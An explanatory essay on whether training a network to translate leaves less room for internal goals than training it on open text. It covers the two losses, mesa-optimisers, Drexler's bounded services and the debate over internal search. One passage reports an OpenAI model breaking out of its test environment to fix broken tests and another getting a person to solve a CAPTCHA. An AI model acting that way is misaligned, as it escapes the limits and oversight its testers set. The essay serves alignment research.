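# Does training a model to translate leave less room for goals of its own than training it on open text?

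## What translation models, language models and goals are

Machine translation is the use of computers to translate text from one language into another. Neural networks replaced older statistical methods in the 2010s, and *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) puts Google Translate alone at hundreds of billions of words a day. A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. Training changes the weights a little at a time to reduce a measure of error, called the loss. A translation model is trained on a parallel corpus, a collection of texts that exist in two languages, such as the proceedings of the European Parliament. A language model is trained on ordinary text of every kind, where its only task is to predict what comes next.

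AI safety researchers have asked whether training can leave a network with something like a goal, meaning an outcome that it represents internally and steers towards, even where its designers never intended it. Training on translation and training on open text are more closely related than they first seem. The intuition that translation is less worrying comes from the narrowness of the task. The source text determines much of a translation, whereas a general text predictor has to handle anything people write, including their schemes and arguments.

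### The two losses

Both kinds of model work with tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Let $x$ be a source text and $y_1, \dots, y_T$ the tokens of the reference, the human translation that serves as the target. The loss for translation is

$$L_{\text{translation}} = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p(y_t \mid y_1, \dots, y_{t-1}, x)$$

and the loss for open text, where $y$ is now simply some document, is

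$$L_{\text{open text}} = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p(y_t \mid y_1, \dots, y_{t-1}).$$

In each formula, $p$ is the probability that the network gives to the actual next token. A probability of 1 adds nothing to the sum and a small probability adds a lot, so the loss falls as the network gives the actual text a higher probability. A source-conditioned objective trains the network to give a higher probability to a given target text when it has a given source text as input. Open-text language modelling trains it to give a higher probability to each next token in ordinary text, with no separate source.

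On paper two things separate them. The source $x$ stands behind the bar in the translation loss and is missing from the other. And the translation loss counts target tokens only, so the network pays no penalty for being unable to predict the source. Vardasbi, Pessoa Pires and colleagues (2023), in *State Spaces Aren't Enough*, make the kinship plain by writing source and target one after the other as a single string and applying the ordinary language-modelling loss to the whole. The sum splits in two:

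$$-\log p(x, y) = -\sum_{j} \log p(x_j \mid x_1, \dots, x_{j-1}) \; - \sum_{t} \log p(y_t \mid y_1, \dots, y_{t-1}, x).$$

The left-hand sum is the language modelling loss on the source, and the right-hand sum is exactly the translation loss. Translation training is therefore language modelling on joined pairs without the source term. Vardasbi and colleagues dropped that term because keeping it made their translations worse. An earlier paper, *Is Encoder-Decoder Redundant for Neural Machine Translation?* (2022), kept it as an option with adjustable weight, to help the network represent the source better. The same algebra means that a bilingual web page in a general corpus also trains an ordinary language model on the translation loss, along with everything else.

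Both losses reward agreement with one fixed text. Neither contains a term for what the text brings about once somebody reads it.

### One sentence through an encoder-decoder

The classic translation network has two parts. An encoder turns the source into an intermediate representation $h$, and a decoder produces the target one token at a time from $h$ and the tokens so far:

$$h = \text{encoder}(x), \qquad y_{t+1} = \text{decoder}(h, y_1, \dots, y_t).$$

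Jurafsky and Martin use the sentence "The green witch arrived", whose reference translation in Spanish is "Llegó la bruja verde". If each word is one token, the encoder computes a vector, which is a list of numbers, for each of the four English words. It does this by attention, which combines each word's vector with a weighted mixture of the others, so the vector for "green" includes information about "witch". The four vectors together are $h$.

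The decoder then has $h$ but no Spanish yet, and it outputs a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The reference begins with "Llegó" ("arrived"), although the English verb comes last, so the first term of the loss is minus the logarithm of the probability of "Llegó". For the next position the decoder has $h$ and "Llegó", and the second term uses the probability of "la" in the same way. The network then has to skip the English adjective and translate the noun first, giving "bruja" and then "verde". Suppose the four probabilities are 0.6, 0.9, 0.9 and 0.95. Their product, about 0.46, is the probability of the whole translation, and the loss is about 0.77 (with natural logarithms). Some of the remaining 0.4 at the first step probably went to "La", as in "La bruja verde llegó", which is also decent Spanish. The loss still penalizes the network for this, because the reference begins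 with "Llegó".

The decoder has access to the source at every step through a second set of attention weights, called cross-attention, which runs from the Spanish side to the English vectors. Stahlberg's survey *Neural Machine Translation* (2019) shows these weights for the German translation of "history is a great teacher". The weight for "ist" falls mainly on "is", though nobody had trained the system to match up words. Vardasbi and colleagues built translators without attention, in which a fixed-size state had to hold the whole source. These scored about 4 points lower on BLEU, a measure of overlap with a reference translation. The gap was 1.9 points on short sentences and 5 on the longest, and adding cross-attention closed it.

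At each training step, the decoder receives the earlier tokens of the reference translation, even where it would have chosen different ones. The loss doesn't depend on any text the decoder generates, which will matter in the discussion of reinforcement learning.

### The same task in a decoder-only model

Most language models are decoder-only, meaning they have no separate encoder. They put the instructions, source text and output into one string and process it with a single stack of layers, in which each position can draw only on earlier positions. *Beyond Decoder-only* (2025) argues that such a model can be seen as a variant of the older encoder-decoder design in which the same layers do the work of both encoder and decoder.

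A decoder-only model can be a fully source-conditioned translator, with no training on open text. *Scaling Laws of Decoder-Only Models on the Multilingual Machine Translation Task* (Caillaut, Qader and colleagues, 2024) describes six decoder-only networks, with between 70 million and 7 billion parameters, trained from scratch on sentence pairs alone. One training string holds "The buyer pays at an ATM.", a marker for the end of the source, markers for languages and subject area, and then "L'acheteur effectue le paiement sur les bornes automatiques." The loss excludes the source text, so only about half of the roughly 200 billion tokens each network processed counted towards it.

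Caillaut and colleagues packed many unrelated pairs into one string without blocking attention between them, so each translation was conditioned on a little more than $x$, and the networks had to learn to ignore earlier pairs. This packing also unintentionally taught them to treat the end-of-text marker from the previous pair as a signal that a new translation was beginning. When the marker was absent at test time, the smallest model's BLEU score dropped from 41.1 to 30.8.

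The field has moved towards decoder-only models. At WMT 2023, the yearly machine translation competition, 16 of 17 participants entered an encoder-decoder system, by Caillaut and colleagues' count. *Gender Disambiguation in Machine Translation* (Manna, Mohebbi and colleagues, 2026) describes the current state of the art as predominantly decoder-only language models, which developers first train on huge general corpora and often adapt afterwards, so a leading translation model today has usually been trained with both losses.

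### Scores, decoding and the system around the network

Reinforcement learning trains on scores of the model's own outputs instead of a reference. The model produces a text, a person or program rates it, and an update rule (in language work, usually some form of policy gradient) makes highly rated texts more probable. The training is meant to raise the average score, or expected return.

Decoding is the step outside the network that turns its probabilities into one output text. One method is beam search, which extends several partial translations at once. Decoding needs such a method because there are too many possible translations to check them all. Stahlberg calculates that with a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, there are more possible translations of 20 tokens or fewer than atoms in the observable universe.

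A network maps a string to probabilities. A system includes the network and any code or other models around it, and can do things the network does not. In *UvA-MT's Participation in the WMT26 General Translation Shared Task*, Wu, Troshin and colleagues (2026) had a language model write a pool of candidate translations for each passage, one after another, with a prompt to refine. Other calls to language models then judged the candidates in pairs, and the winner of a round-robin vote became the entry. This system searches for a good translation by a standard of quality, but the search happens in the tournament and is not evidence about whether any of the networks searches internally.

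### Goals, search and mesa-optimisers

For this comparison, a goal is an internal representation of an outcome that the network uses to select outputs and that would also steer it in new situations. New situations matter because different goals can produce the same behavior in training. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) illustrates this with a maze in which every door is red. A network rewarded for reaching doors may learn to seek either doors or red things, and its behavior during training would look the same. The two goals would lead to different behavior in a maze with blue doors and red objects that are not doors.

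Internal search is computation inside the network that compares candidate continuations or actions before the network produces one. Hubinger and colleagues call a trained network a mesa-optimiser only if it searches through a space of possibilities for those that do well by an objective "explicitly represented within the system". They call this the mesa-objective, and it may differ from the base objective used in training. A bottle cap keeps water in the bottle very reliably because its designer optimised it to do so, but the cap itself optimises nothing. Hubinger and colleagues say the same of an ordinary image classifier, which is a product of optimisation but generally performs none.

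This strict definition seems to exclude some systems that pursue goals. People pursue goals, yet presumably no part of the brain holds an explicit function that the rest maximises, and a small network that does no search can still learn to head for the wrong object in a simple game. Hubinger and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that it is unclear whether search is necessary or sufficient for a coherent objective. It therefore seems better to ask about goals and search separately, and to treat the mesa-optimiser as the special case that has both.

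A behavioural definition of goals avoids the need to look inside the model. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) illustrates one with a mouse in a maze, then disputes it. Under this definition, the mouse has the goal of reaching the cheese if the hypothesis that it is optimised for reaching the cheese predicts its movements well. This test is a poor one for translation models, and the bottle cap would pass it too. The hypothesis that a good translation model is optimised for accurate translation predicts its outputs very well, but we already know it is optimised for that because we trained it that way.

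Studies of networks' internals offer firmer evidence. In *Goal Encoding in LLMs*, Sen Sharma, Todd and colleagues (2026) require a goal to be present before the action begins, be achievable in different ways, and last while the action is under way. They examined a 32-billion-parameter coding model as it worked through a list of small programming tasks. From the outputs of 122 attention heads (the units that do the mixing described above), they could usually identify the next task several tokens before the code for it started. When they transplanted this activity into the model's processing of a half-written program in another language, the model carried out the same task there, using different tokens. This is causal evidence, which is the right kind to look for. *Where's the Plan?* (2026) explicitly distinguishes between information that a researcher can decode from a network and information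 that changes the output when replaced. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026), a study of a language model moving through grid worlds, found plenty of decodable information, but simple replacements did not reliably change what the model did.

Still, Sen Sharma and colleagues found something weaker than a goal of the network's own. On their account, the model repeatedly works out the current task from the instructions in the prompt and compares it with the code so far, so the outcome it works towards comes from the prompt. A translation model that looks back at its source text at every step might well have states of this kind, and it would be odd to find them alarming. It would be worrying if a model kept working towards the same outcome when the prompt or source text called for a different one.

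### Search without a goal, and bias without either

A language model writing a rhyming couplet might search internally without serving a goal. If the first line ends in "fright", the second should end in a word such as "night" or "light". Before writing the second line, the network could compare several of these words and choose the one the line can reach most naturally. That would be internal search, but it would serve only to predict how couplets go. The need for a rhyme comes from this couplet and ends with it, and would not make the word "night" more likely in a recipe or a news report.

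Whether present models do this is less settled. In *What's the plan?* (2026), steering Gemma2 9B towards a different rhyme changed the last word of the line and probably the words leading up to it. *Planning or Improvisation?* (2026) reports that in small open models the effect of such steering had disappeared six words later, which is consistent with a network that chooses its rhyme only when it reaches the end of the line. Holding a single end word in advance is also only a limited kind of planning. It isn't search, which requires comparing candidates. The couplet is still enough to show that the two notions are distinct.

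Gender bias in translation is a well-documented example of a consistent bias that involves neither search nor a goal. The English word "mechanic" has no gender, but Italian requires either the masculine "il meccanico" or the feminine "la meccanica". Test sentences include a "he" or "she" that shows which is correct. Manna and colleagues report that OPUS-MT, an encoder-decoder translator, gets the gender right for 70.1% of the men and 20.6% of the women. Llama2, a decoder-only language model, gets it right for 80.8% and 23.3%. For pairs of sentences that differ only in the pronoun, OPUS-MT translates both correctly in 6.1% of cases and Llama2 in 13.1%. *Are We Paying Attention to Her?* (2025) had already found that encoder-decoder translators keep the masculine form for stereotypically male jobs when the source sentence uses "she".

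This preference for masculine nouns is stable, carries over to new sentences, and sometimes overrides the source. Masculine forms are more frequent in the training text, and the network's probabilities reflect that, which is enough to explain the preference. Someone who saw only the outputs might say that the system "wants" masculine nouns, but this explanation doesn't require it to represent an outcome or weigh alternatives. Output counts can't rule out a richer mechanism, but these counts can be explained without one. The bias also appears under both kinds of training, so it doesn't help distinguish them.

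### Three comparisons

The question of whether translation training leaves less room for goals involves three comparisons, and the answer to one may not apply to the others.

One comparison is between models trained to translate and models trained on open text. Ideally, the two would share an architecture and differ only in their training objective. Caillaut and colleagues came close to this by copying the designs of their translators almost exactly from Pythia, a family of open-text language models. But the training data also differ, since the translators learned from single sentence pairs and Pythia from whole documents. A difference between the networks could therefore come from the data, the objective or both.

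Another comparison is between supervised training and reinforcement learning on translation, which put different pressures on the network even though the task is equally narrow. Supervised training rewards the network only for predicting the next token of a reference translation that someone else wrote. Reinforcement learning replaces the reference with a score, so it rewards whatever the scorer rates highly, which may include things no translator would have written.

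The remaining comparison is between the network and the whole system. The tournament that Wu and colleagues ran would select just as strongly if every network in it had only learned habits. Conversely, a translator decoded by taking the most probable token at each step might contain search that no one designed.

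## Why a bounded task might need no internal optimiser

In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) made an early argument that AI could become extremely capable without acquiring goals, using translation as the example. AI safety researchers in the 2010s often pictured a single superintelligent agent with plans for the world. Drexler instead described a future in which many separate AI services each perform a task and then stop.

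### Drexler's argument

Drexler's argument starts with the translator's task, which is to map an input text to an output text. The task is bounded because it ends once the output exists, and episodic because each text is a separate job. Drexler sets no limit on how much the translator knows. Knowledge of psychology, history, chemistry and engineering helps with texts about those subjects, so the best service might know more about each than any person does. Google's translators of the time already showed some of this breadth. One handled twelve language pairs with no more parameters than the version for a single pair, and it represented sentences with the same meaning similarly whatever their language.

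Suppose developers optimise the system for both quality and efficiency. Computation that doesn't improve the translation makes the system less efficient, so thorough optimisation would remove it. The resulting system would apply its vast knowledge only to translation. Drexler compares this to the way a race car can't carry a load of passengers and a bus will never set a land speed record. He concludes that there is little to gain from modelling such a service as an agent with preferences about the future of the world, and that even superhuman knowledge need not lead to strategic behaviour.

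Drexler's argument depends heavily on efficiency, but the translation loss has no term for it. An ordinary network also does the same amount of arithmetic for each token whether or not every part contributes, so off-task machinery adds no computation once the network's size is fixed. Developers introduce pressure for efficiency when they choose a smaller network or penalise large weights. Drexler makes his argument conditional on computing costs counting substantially in the optimisation, and he suggests that developers could set them higher than the real costs to shape the system. His argument is therefore partly advice on how to train a system, and a developer who trains a very large translator without following it gets less assurance.

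The argument excludes computation that doesn't serve translation, such as plans for the translator's own future, but it allows for internal search among candidate translations. If comparing three versions of a pun produces a better translation, optimising for quality would favour the comparison.

Drexler had imagined a collection of specialised services, but by 2023 a single large language model could translate, summarise, answer medical questions and write code. When he revisited his report, he kept his main point about translation, that broad knowledge is compatible with bounded behavior. Fine-tuning and prompting could still keep a general model on a task, though imperfectly. He found it less reassuring that a language model, given the right prompt, would play an AI that proposes plans for world conquest, and he now thought general agents would be easier to develop than he had expected.

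These concessions concern models trained on open text and don't show that a network trained only on sentence pairs would do the same. The 2019 argument therefore holds up best for dedicated translation models, which the field has been moving away from.

### Would efficiency keep the translator separate?

Richard Ngo's *Comments on CAIS* (2019), which discusses Drexler's Comprehensive AI Services model, gives a reason why the field might have moved that way. People use most of the same mental faculties for most of their tasks. If many AI services also share the faculties they need, it probably takes fewer resources to build those faculties once, in a single system, and fewer still if that system can learn new tasks without retraining. Ngo is considering the resources needed for all the services together, while Drexler considers those needed for one.

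Ngo's point looks right for translation. Much of what a network needs to understand a source text is also useful for summarising it or answering questions about it, and developers now train general models that do all of these. Drexler later replied that language models should change expectations, but that he was not persuaded that such a wide range of knowledge and skill must sit in one undifferentiated system. He may be right, but the efficiency argument alone no longer shows that a model that translates well will have only a translator's abilities.

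Ngo worried more about combining services. He argued that powerful services are hard to make safe individually, while weak ones are hard to combine into anything that competes with a unified agent. An overseer that assigned work to other services would need broad knowledge and long episodes to carry out its plans, and if it had goals, it could use the services to pursue them. But Ngo accepted that developers can train many individual services to be bounded and short-sighted, so his objection is mostly about what people would build around a translator.

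### Do tools turn into agents?

In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, Gwern argues that AIs which only supply information will lose out to AIs that act. Part of the case is economic. If a person who checks each decision accounts for half of the delay, improving the AI can at most double the speed of the process, which creates pressure to remove the person. Users also want results more than advice.

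The pressure to replace tools with agents seems weaker for translation than for driving or trading. Someone who wants to read a foreign novel needs only the translated text. A company negotiating a deal abroad might prefer an agent that conducts the whole correspondence, but that would be a different product. Even if it contained a translation model, buying it wouldn't change what that model had learned.

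Gwern also argues that agency makes a system more intelligent, using translation as an example. On this view, a network that can choose how to compute its answer will do better than one that can't, and attention counts as such a choice because it lets a translation model return to the important parts of the source. But attention only mixes vectors, without representing an outcome or comparing candidates. Open-text models also use attention, so it can't distinguish them from translation models.

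Gwern also gives a more telling example, in which developers score a whole translation for quality and use tree search or reinforcement learning to raise the score. This may give better results than choosing likely tokens one at a time, so it is a good reason to expect people to add optimisation to translators. But it is no reason to think that a source-conditioned objective produces optimisation inside the network, because training on a quality score replaces the task of matching a reference translation.

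Gwern's essay also includes a short proof that the best agent must be at least as good as the best tool, since an agent can decline to act and simply answer. Gwern notes that this assumes the agent has enough data to learn when acting doesn't help. The proof allows the two to be equally good, which seems likely when the source text is fixed and there is nothing to act on. It compares only the best possible systems, so it doesn't show what a particular training run will produce.

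Other versions of the objection depend even more on the task. *Tools want to become agents* argues that a tool looking for the best plan to achieve a goal has to consider all of its controller's resources, including itself. Since the tool might be extremely capable, the best plan might use it as an agent. This argument applies only when someone asks the tool for a plan. If someone asks for an English translation of a German business plan, the right answer is the same plan in English, and adding a role for the translator would be a mistranslation.

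*Aren't AIs just tools?*, a page on the website of the AI risk book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, claims that training AIs to be more effective tends to make them more driven. It cites OpenAI's o1, which broke out of its test environment to fix broken tests, and another OpenAI model that thought of a way to get a person to solve a CAPTCHA for it. Both were general models with an outcome to reach, and OpenAI had trained o1 with reinforcement learning. The examples are a reason to be careful about adding reinforcement learning to a translator, but they are little evidence about training one to predict reference translations.

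In his *Book Review* (2019) of Drexler's report, Scott Alexander imagines a superintelligent Google Translate that handles multilingual puns with ease and doesn't even "want" to get better at translating. But he wonders whether agency can be separated from thinking. People decide where to look, which books to read and whose advice to seek, and perhaps at some point the best AI systems will have to do the same. Human translators do this when they look up a term or write to the author. A standard translation model, however, receives the whole source text at once and has nobody to ask, so its training never rewards a well-chosen question. Giving it a dictionary or web search, and rewarding it for using them well, would change that.

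In the comments on the review, one reader described how translation might stop being episodic. If Google trained Translate continuously on new conversations, its translations could influence the conversations from which it later learned. David Krueger, then a doctoral student working on this topic, replied that feedback and influence don't automatically give a system an incentive to use its influence, because developers can make the system myopic. The supervised translation loss is myopic in this sense, because each update depends on the probability of the current reference and doesn't reward the network for making later references easier to predict.

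### A model of when search pays

A translation model with no goals beyond its text might still search internally for a good translation. Hubinger and colleagues asked in general when training is likely to produce a mesa-optimiser, a model with both internal search and an objective. They offered hypotheses and no experiments, because they expected mesa-optimisers mainly in systems more advanced than those of 2019. They wrote largely with reinforcement learning in mind, and a commenter on the forum version of this part of the paper, *Conditions for Mesa-Optimization*, pointed out that it seemed to leave out supervised learning, which could also produce mesa-optimisers. Most of the paper's reasoning is about the task, so we can at least try applying it to the translation and open-text losses.

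Optimisation can be measured in bits. An optimiser applies one bit each time it halves the set of remaining possibilities, so choosing one translation from eight equally eligible candidates takes three bits. Reaching a given level of performance takes some minimum number of bits. These can come from training, which can select a network with very good heuristics, or from the network itself, which can select good outputs at run time. A few simple rules are enough to play tic-tac-toe well, but the best programs for chess and Go in 2019 combined learned heuristics with an explicit search through possible moves.

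Suppose that a task has $N$ instances, and that each needs a completely different policy, or way of choosing outputs. Training applies $P$ bits in total. The network applies $x$ bits of its own on each instance, and training has to spend $f(x)$ bits to produce a network that can do this. The remaining $P - f(x)$ bits go into habits, and training has to spread them over all $N$ instances. Hubinger and colleagues assume that training will choose the $x$ that gives each instance the most optimisation in total:

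$$x^* = \operatorname{arg\,max}_x \; \frac{P - f(x)}{N} + x, \qquad \text{with } f(x) \leq P.$$

A model has to learn to search only once, and that ability helps with every instance, whereas each habit helps with only one. Learning to search therefore becomes more worthwhile as the number of instances grows.

As an invented example, let the training used by $x$ bits of search be $f(x) = 10x^2$, and let $P = 1000$. The total is greatest where one more bit of search uses exactly $N$ bits of training, because those $N$ bits would otherwise provide one bit of habit on each of the $N$ instances. The slope of $10x^2$ is $20x$, so $20x = N$ and $x^* = N/20$.

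| Instances ($N$) | Search bits ($x^*$) | Habit bits per instance | Total per instance | Total with no search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1 | 49.5 | 50.5 | 50 |
| 100 | 5 | 7.5 | 12.5 | 10 |
| 200 | 10 | 0 | 10 | 5 |

With 20 instances, search adds only half a bit to what habits alone would achieve. With 100, it raises the total by a quarter. With 200, the whole training budget goes into the ability to search, so $x$ stays at 10 for any larger number of instances. As long as search doesn't take up the whole budget, more training gives the network better habits but no additional search, because $x^* = N/20$ doesn't depend on $P$.

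### What counts as an instance of translation

If every sentence counts as a separate instance, $N$ is enormous, because almost any sentence longer than a few words is new. The model would then predict a translator that does nothing but search. But the model assumes that each instance needs a completely different policy, which isn't true of sentences. The rule that puts a Spanish color adjective after its noun works for both "the green witch" and "a red car".

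The predicted amount of search depends on what one counts. If 20 independent rules are enough to translate a corpus of 10,000 sentences, then with the invented numbers above, counting sentences gives $N = 10{,}000$ and the maximum amount of search, $x = 10$, while counting rules gives $N = 20$ and $x = 1$. Hubinger and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that $N$ is somewhat vague, because one can divide an environment into instances at several levels. They suggest holding all but one level constant and asking what happens as diversity changes at that level. This helps with comparisons but doesn't give a value of $N$ for translation.

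Counting rules seems closer to what the model requires. A commenter on *Conditions for Mesa-Optimization* invented a game that shows what a task with a truly large $N$ would look like. Two players take turns adding A or B to a string. After each move, the string is replaced by its hash, a scrambled code that changes unpredictably if even one letter of the string changes. After ten turns, the first bit of the result decides the winner. A habit learned on one string seems useless on another, so a good player apparently has to search through the possible moves. Translation is usually very different. If "witch" becomes "queen" in "The green witch arrived", the Spanish changes from "Llegó la bruja verde" to "Llegó la reina verde", and only one word differs.

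A translator that could compare candidate translations would have an advantage on some texts. A translated limerick, for example, has to rhyme, scan and still be funny, and a solution for one limerick rarely helps with the next. But limericks are rare in the parliamentary proceedings and similar documents that fill parallel corpora, so they contribute little to the loss.

Open text is also full of shared regularities. Another commenter made this point about GPT-2, an early language model trained on open text, which did well on many tasks with the same policy of predicting the next token. The commenter took this as a sign that the assumption of completely distinct policies fails. So $N$ for open text is also much smaller than the number of documents.

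Open text still seems at least as diverse as translation under any consistent way of counting, since a general web corpus contains translations along with chess games, proofs, arguments and computer code. If the toy model is right, training on open text should therefore produce at least as much internal search as training on translation. Nobody knows $f$ or $N$ for either, so the size of any difference is unknown.

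Hubinger and colleagues conclude from the point about diversity that developers might make mesa-optimisers less likely by restricting the tasks on which they train AI systems, and they cite Drexler's services as a way to do this. This advice follows from the diversity argument, so it isn't further evidence for it. Translation also restricts only the operation the model performs, because the texts can be about anything people want translated.

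### Where the model assumes its result

The model's result depends on the assumption that $f(x)$, the effort needed to build an optimiser, is the same for every $N$. Hubinger and colleagues justify this by saying that optimisation is a general algorithm that looks the same in any environment. A commenter on *Conditions for Mesa-Optimization* called the assumption blatantly false, arguing that a useful search procedure has to contain knowledge of its domain, or it will repeat work that training has already done. The commenter added that many problems that are very hard in general are easy for a procedure that exploits their structure. One co-author agreed that the effort varies with the environment, but replied that the result requires only that environments differ much more in how much optimisation they need than in how hard it is to build an optimiser for them.

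The result changes if $f(x)$ grows in proportion to the number of instances, so that $f(x) = \tfrac{N}{2}x^2$. At $N = 20$ this is the same $10x^2$ as before, and the best $x$ is again 1. But the slope is now $Nx$, which equals $N$ at $x = 1$ for any $N$. The best $x$ therefore stays at 1 until the budget runs out at $N = 2000$, so greater diversity no longer favors search.

Translation seems closer to this second version. To search among candidate translations, a network needs a way to rank them, and at run time it has no reference translation to compare them with. Ranking them therefore requires knowledge of the vocabulary, grammar, idioms and register of two languages. Each regularity needed to translate well is also needed to judge translations well, so useful search becomes more demanding as the task becomes more varied. Search may still help somewhat, since recognising a good pun is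 easier than inventing one. For routine sentences, though, a network that has learned enough to pick out the best candidate has probably learned enough to write it directly.

The model also assumes that training will find the best value of $x$. Actual training changes the weights in small steps, each of which tends to reduce the loss. Hubinger and colleagues note that a search procedure may bring no benefit until a large part of it is in place, so training might never produce one. The network also has limited computation for searching. These obstacles apply to training on both translation and open text. Translation systems often have some search in the program around the network as well, and Hubinger and colleagues suggest that such hard-coded optimisation may leave the network less to gain from searching internally.

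Researchers also disagreed about how well a system can perform on habits alone. AlphaZero, a program that learned chess and Go by playing against itself, combines a network with a hard-coded tree search. A commenter expected the network to remain very good without the search, and to keep improving if it were made larger and trained longer. One of the paper's authors estimated that the network alone played at about the level of an International Master, which is strong but not superhuman, and suspected that it was already doing some search internally. If habits alone can produce chess that strong, they can presumably do better in translation, where similar inputs usually have similar answers.

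### Compression

Hubinger and colleagues give another reason to expect search, which applies even when the task isn't diverse. Training tends to favor simple networks, and a search procedure can be simpler than the complicated set of rules it replaces. In their example, listing every turn in the solution to a long maze takes more information than describing a general procedure for solving mazes. If training favors short descriptions strongly enough, it might produce a network that can solve any maze, even though it has seen only one.

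A translation model has to compress, because it can't store an answer for every sentence. It could do this by search, but also by other general procedures, such as applying grammar. Search shortens the model's description only when the test of success is short, such as reaching the exit of a maze or checkmate in chess. No comparably short test exists for a good Spanish translation of an English sentence, and Drexler observes that nothing in the development of translation systems formally specifies what it means to translate. A translator that used search would have to store a long test, which would take up most of the space that search saved.

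Open text contains more material that a short test can check, such as chess games and mathematical proofs. A network predicting the next move in a game could sometimes benefit from working it out. If the same game appears in a book to be translated, the source already contains the moves, and the network only has to convert them to the other language's notation.

Compression also complicates Drexler's appeal to efficiency, because an efficient network can be a small one or a fast one. Hubinger and colleagues expect these two goals to have opposite effects. Penalizing the length of the network's description should favor search, which is compact, while penalizing running time should favor habits, which are quick. Developers of a translation app for phones want the network to be both small and fast, so wanting efficiency doesn't settle whether it will search. Drexler's reasoning still gives them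 reason to expect any search to serve the translation.

### Modelling people

The last task condition concerns people, who often act as optimisers. A network that predicts them may need to represent optimisation, and Hubinger and colleagues suggest that it could use the same mechanisms for its own optimisation. This might happen even when the task isn't explicitly about people, because people wrote the training data.

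The inference from representing optimisation to doing it is open to doubt. A commenter on *Conditions for Mesa-Optimization* objected that a system that can reason about photosynthesis can't thereby do photosynthesis, but found arithmetic a less clear case and allowed that optimisation might be general enough to be an exception. Another commenter noted that the argument conflates two kinds of human modelling. A network might represent what people want as information about them, or it might itself come to reason like a person, with similar goals, because that is a good way to reproduce what people write. The second kind would make the network a mesa-optimiser to the extent that people are. A reply in the same discussion found this more plausible for distinctly human tasks, such as writing fiction or judging criminal cases, and called the argument "pretty speculative".

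Translation clearly needs the first kind. Spanish has a familiar and a formal word for "you", so a translator from English often has to work out how the speaker regards the listener. The translator may also have to recognise sarcasm, or see that a polite sentence is a threat. For the second kind, the obvious person to imitate is the human who wrote the reference translation. That person chooses between possible versions, and a network might learn to choose similarly, but the choices are about how to express what somebody else has already said.

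A model trained on open text has to predict what people will decide to say. Suppose a woman discusses a job offer for two pages of a letter and then says she will turn it down. Predicting her decision from those two pages depends on what she wants and how she weighs the salary against moving her family. An internal model of her reasoning would help, and perhaps so would an internal process that reasons as she does. A translation model is given the whole letter, including her decision. It needs to understand the decision well enough to put it into Spanish, but it doesn't need to predict it.

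## What predicting open text demands beyond translating

Besides people's decisions, a text predictor has to anticipate other things that a translator can simply read. Suppose a web page prints a hash, which is a scrambled code, followed by the password that produced it. The page's author already had the password and only had to paste it after the hash. A network that predicts the page from left to right sees the hash first, so it can predict the password only by unscrambling the hash. This is practically impossible with a strong hash, but with a weak one it would reduce the loss, and the network would be doing something harder than the author did. A translator working on the same page only has to copy both strings.

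Reference lists are a less contrived example. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic traced how its model Claude 3.5 Haiku predicts the year in a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. They found evidence that the model adds 36 to 1959, the year before the journal's founding, to get 1995. One feature inside the network (a pattern of activity that responds to a particular concept) is active when the model adds a number ending in 6 to a number ending in 9. The model also uses this feature for plain sums, and here it helped produce the final 5. When the researchers swapped in the feature for two numbers ending in 9, the prediction changed to 1998. A model translating the same citation can copy "1995" from the source text, so its training doesn't reward it for doing the sum.

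### What the source leaves to the translator

The source text doesn't always determine the translation, though. Suppose a referee writes of a former employee, "I can't recommend him highly enough." This is probably warm praise, but a malicious referee could mean that the employee doesn't deserve a strong recommendation. If the target language can't keep the double meaning, the translator has to decide what the referee intended, using the rest of the letter and some idea of how people write references.

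Translation training therefore rewards a network for modelling authors, including their intentions, but less often than training on open text does, because a translation can leave many ambiguities unresolved.

A translator also has to plan word order. "An accident happened yesterday" can become "Gestern ist ein Unfall passiert" or "Gestern hat sich ein Unfall ereignet". The verb at the end determines whether the second word is "ist" or "hat", so the network needs some estimate of the last word to give sensible probabilities for the second. If it writes "ist", it can't finish with "ereignet".

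When translating from German to English, the German clause often ends with a verb that English needs near the beginning. A standard translation model handles this easily because it has the whole German sentence before it writes any English. A human interpreter working live may have to guess the verb before the speaker reaches it. In this respect, live interpreting is closer to predicting open text, even though it is still translation.

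### Would a text predictor gain from looking ahead?

Some short-range planning is therefore useful in both tasks. In 2020, soon after OpenAI released GPT-3, a large language model trained on open text, AI safety researchers debated whether such training also rewards internal search.

The argument for search began with rhyme. Suppose a line in a rhyming poem could end in "orange" or "gold", and a network that doesn't account for rhyme gives them probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4. Suppose also that poets complete the couplet 2% of the time after "orange" and 50% of the time after "gold", and that only completed couplets get into print. The weights are then $0.6 \times 0.02 = 0.012$ and $0.4 \times 0.5 = 0.2$, so "gold" should have a probability of about 0.94.

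A program could correct the network's predictions by running a beam search from each candidate next word. It would find many plausible continuations after "gold" and few after "orange", so it could raise the probability of "gold". If this correction made real poems more probable, training would push the weights towards a computation with the same effect, because training rewards making real text more probable. The network might end up doing something like a beam search internally. The search would have to be short, since a transformer, the kind of network used in GPT-3, has a fixed number of layers and can run only a limited number of sequential steps per token. But beam search needs fewer sequential steps than most optimisation methods.

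Sceptics replied that a perfect next-token predictor has nothing to gain from search. Let $z$ be everything that might follow the next token $y_t$. The correct probability of $y_t$ is already a sum over all these continuations:

$$p(y_t \mid y_1, \dots, y_{t-1}) = \sum_z p(y_t, z \mid y_1, \dots, y_{t-1}).$$

In the example, a perfect predictor would give "gold" a probability of 0.94 from the start. Looking at the continuations again couldn't improve this prediction, because the probability already reflects them.

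This is true, but real networks are imperfect, as the proponent of the search argument pointed out, so it matters which computations training favours while the network still makes errors. The sceptics replied that a network could get to 0.94 by learning that poets rarely end lines with "orange", which takes much less computation than a search. It also seems odd to expect the network to divide neatly into a predictor that ignores the future and a search procedure that corrects it. The algebra leaves both possibilities open, since it specifies the right answer but not how a network should compute it.

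Another objection was that a forecast of real text will probably be wrong after a few words, because people write to tell their readers something. If readers could work out the rest of a text from its beginning, the writer would have no reason to finish it. Looking further ahead helps a chess player find a better move, but a text predictor has to guess what a particular author will write next, often without knowing who that author is. Even a byline could be false or part of a story.

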